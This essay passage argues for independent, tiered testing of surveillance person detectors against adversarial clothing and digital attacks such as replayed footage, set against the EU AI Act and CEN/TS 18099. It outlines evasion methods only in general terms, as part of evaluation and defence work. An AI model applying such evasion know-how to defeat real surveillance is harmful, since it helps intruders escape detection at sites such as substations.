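Biometric laboratories usually test cooperative people with their faces close to the camera, and the software accepts or rejects each face at a clear moment. A surveillance detector has to detect people at many distances and angles, and it produces no response when someone evades it, so the laboratory would need its own record of when each volunteer was in view. To test the camouflage shirts fairly, it would also need control garments and counts taken over each whole walk.

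The idea of a species also needs adjusting. A mask recipe can work against many face recognition products, so a laboratory can reuse it. How well adversarial clothes work depends much more on the detector. The first thermal coat of Zhu and colleagues worked far less well against a detector of a different design. If a laboratory reused one coat for every product, it would mostly measure how closely each product resembled the detector the coat was designed to fool.

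Defining a species by the method and the attacker's access would make more sense. At the lowest level, testers could use blankets, crawling and patterns from the internet. At the next, they could design clothes against published detectors and try them on the product. At the highest, they would have the product's own detector and know its defences. Each level would have a fixed number of working days, and the testers would report what they had been unable to try in that time.

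The CEN approach transfers more easily to digital attacks. An attacker could get in through the network cable, the recorder or a software update, and could inject replayed footage, a faint perturbation or images of invented people. However, CEN/TS 18099 concerns identity checks in which the attacker often holds the phone, whereas someone attacking a person detector must first gain access to somebody else's camera. A test of person detectors should report the camera's security and the detector's robustness separately, because an operator can improve one without the other.

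### Should such a test be compulsory?

The best argument for compulsory independent testing is that providers have little reason to look hard for their own weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained detector did well against old adversarial clothes but badly against new ones computed for it. A provider who assessed itself could truthfully report success against the old clothes and never try new ones. The buyer could not run the test with new clothes, because buyers usually lack access to the detector's internals.

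Manufacturers would object to the cost, although the filming need not be very expensive. At three minutes each, the 240 walks in the hypothetical test would take 12 hours, while the British trials of perimeter sensors last about 250 days. If none of 60 sufficiently varied walks in one category evaded the detector, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate for that category was below about 5 per cent. Designing new clothes for each product would cost more, and small companies would be hit hardest. The European Union passed the Omnibus partly because the Act had proved more burdensome than expected.

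This is a good reason not to require the highest level for every camera. If a crowd counter misses a few people in patterned shirts, its total is slightly wrong. But one person can make a detector fail completely if it decides which hours of a recording an investigator watches, or if it guards a substation at night with nobody watching the screen. The expensive test belongs with these uses. The Act's list does not follow this division, since it includes guarding the substation but leaves out selecting which parts of a recording to watch.

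A more serious objection is that test results would quickly go out of date. Researchers publish new attacks every few months, and a software update can replace the detector overnight. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. Retraining could fall under this exemption and still give the detector new weaknesses. The result of an attack test would have to apply only to the exact version tested and expire after a fixed period, and any retraining would have to be followed by at least a short re-test. Even then, a pass would show only that one team failed to beat one version in the time it had. Police who presented a pass as proof that the detector resists all disguises would be worse informed than if they had no test.

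Test results could also help attackers. For example, a burglar could learn what to wear from a report that a detector fails against a particular kind of coat. Laboratories can keep the patterns secret and publish only miss rates by level, and the British authorities already restrict their perimeter ratings to government and critical infrastructure sites. Swearingen's work on the model from Flock's cameras suggests that the weaknesses would not stay secret even if laboratories skipped the test.

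Full secrecy is harder to defend when police use the output as evidence. If a defendant's alibi depends on a camera having missed him, he and the court need to know how often it misses people. A judge could let a defence expert see the full report under a duty of confidentiality, while the public saw only the summary.

The European Commission notes that operators of critical infrastructure can demand compliance with the high-risk requirements in their purchase contracts, without revealing whether the Act obliges them to. A police force buying a crowd counter or a search tool could do the same without waiting for the law to change. But a contract that only repeated Article 15 would be just as vague, so the force should also specify the attacks, the level of effort and the highest miss rate it will accept.
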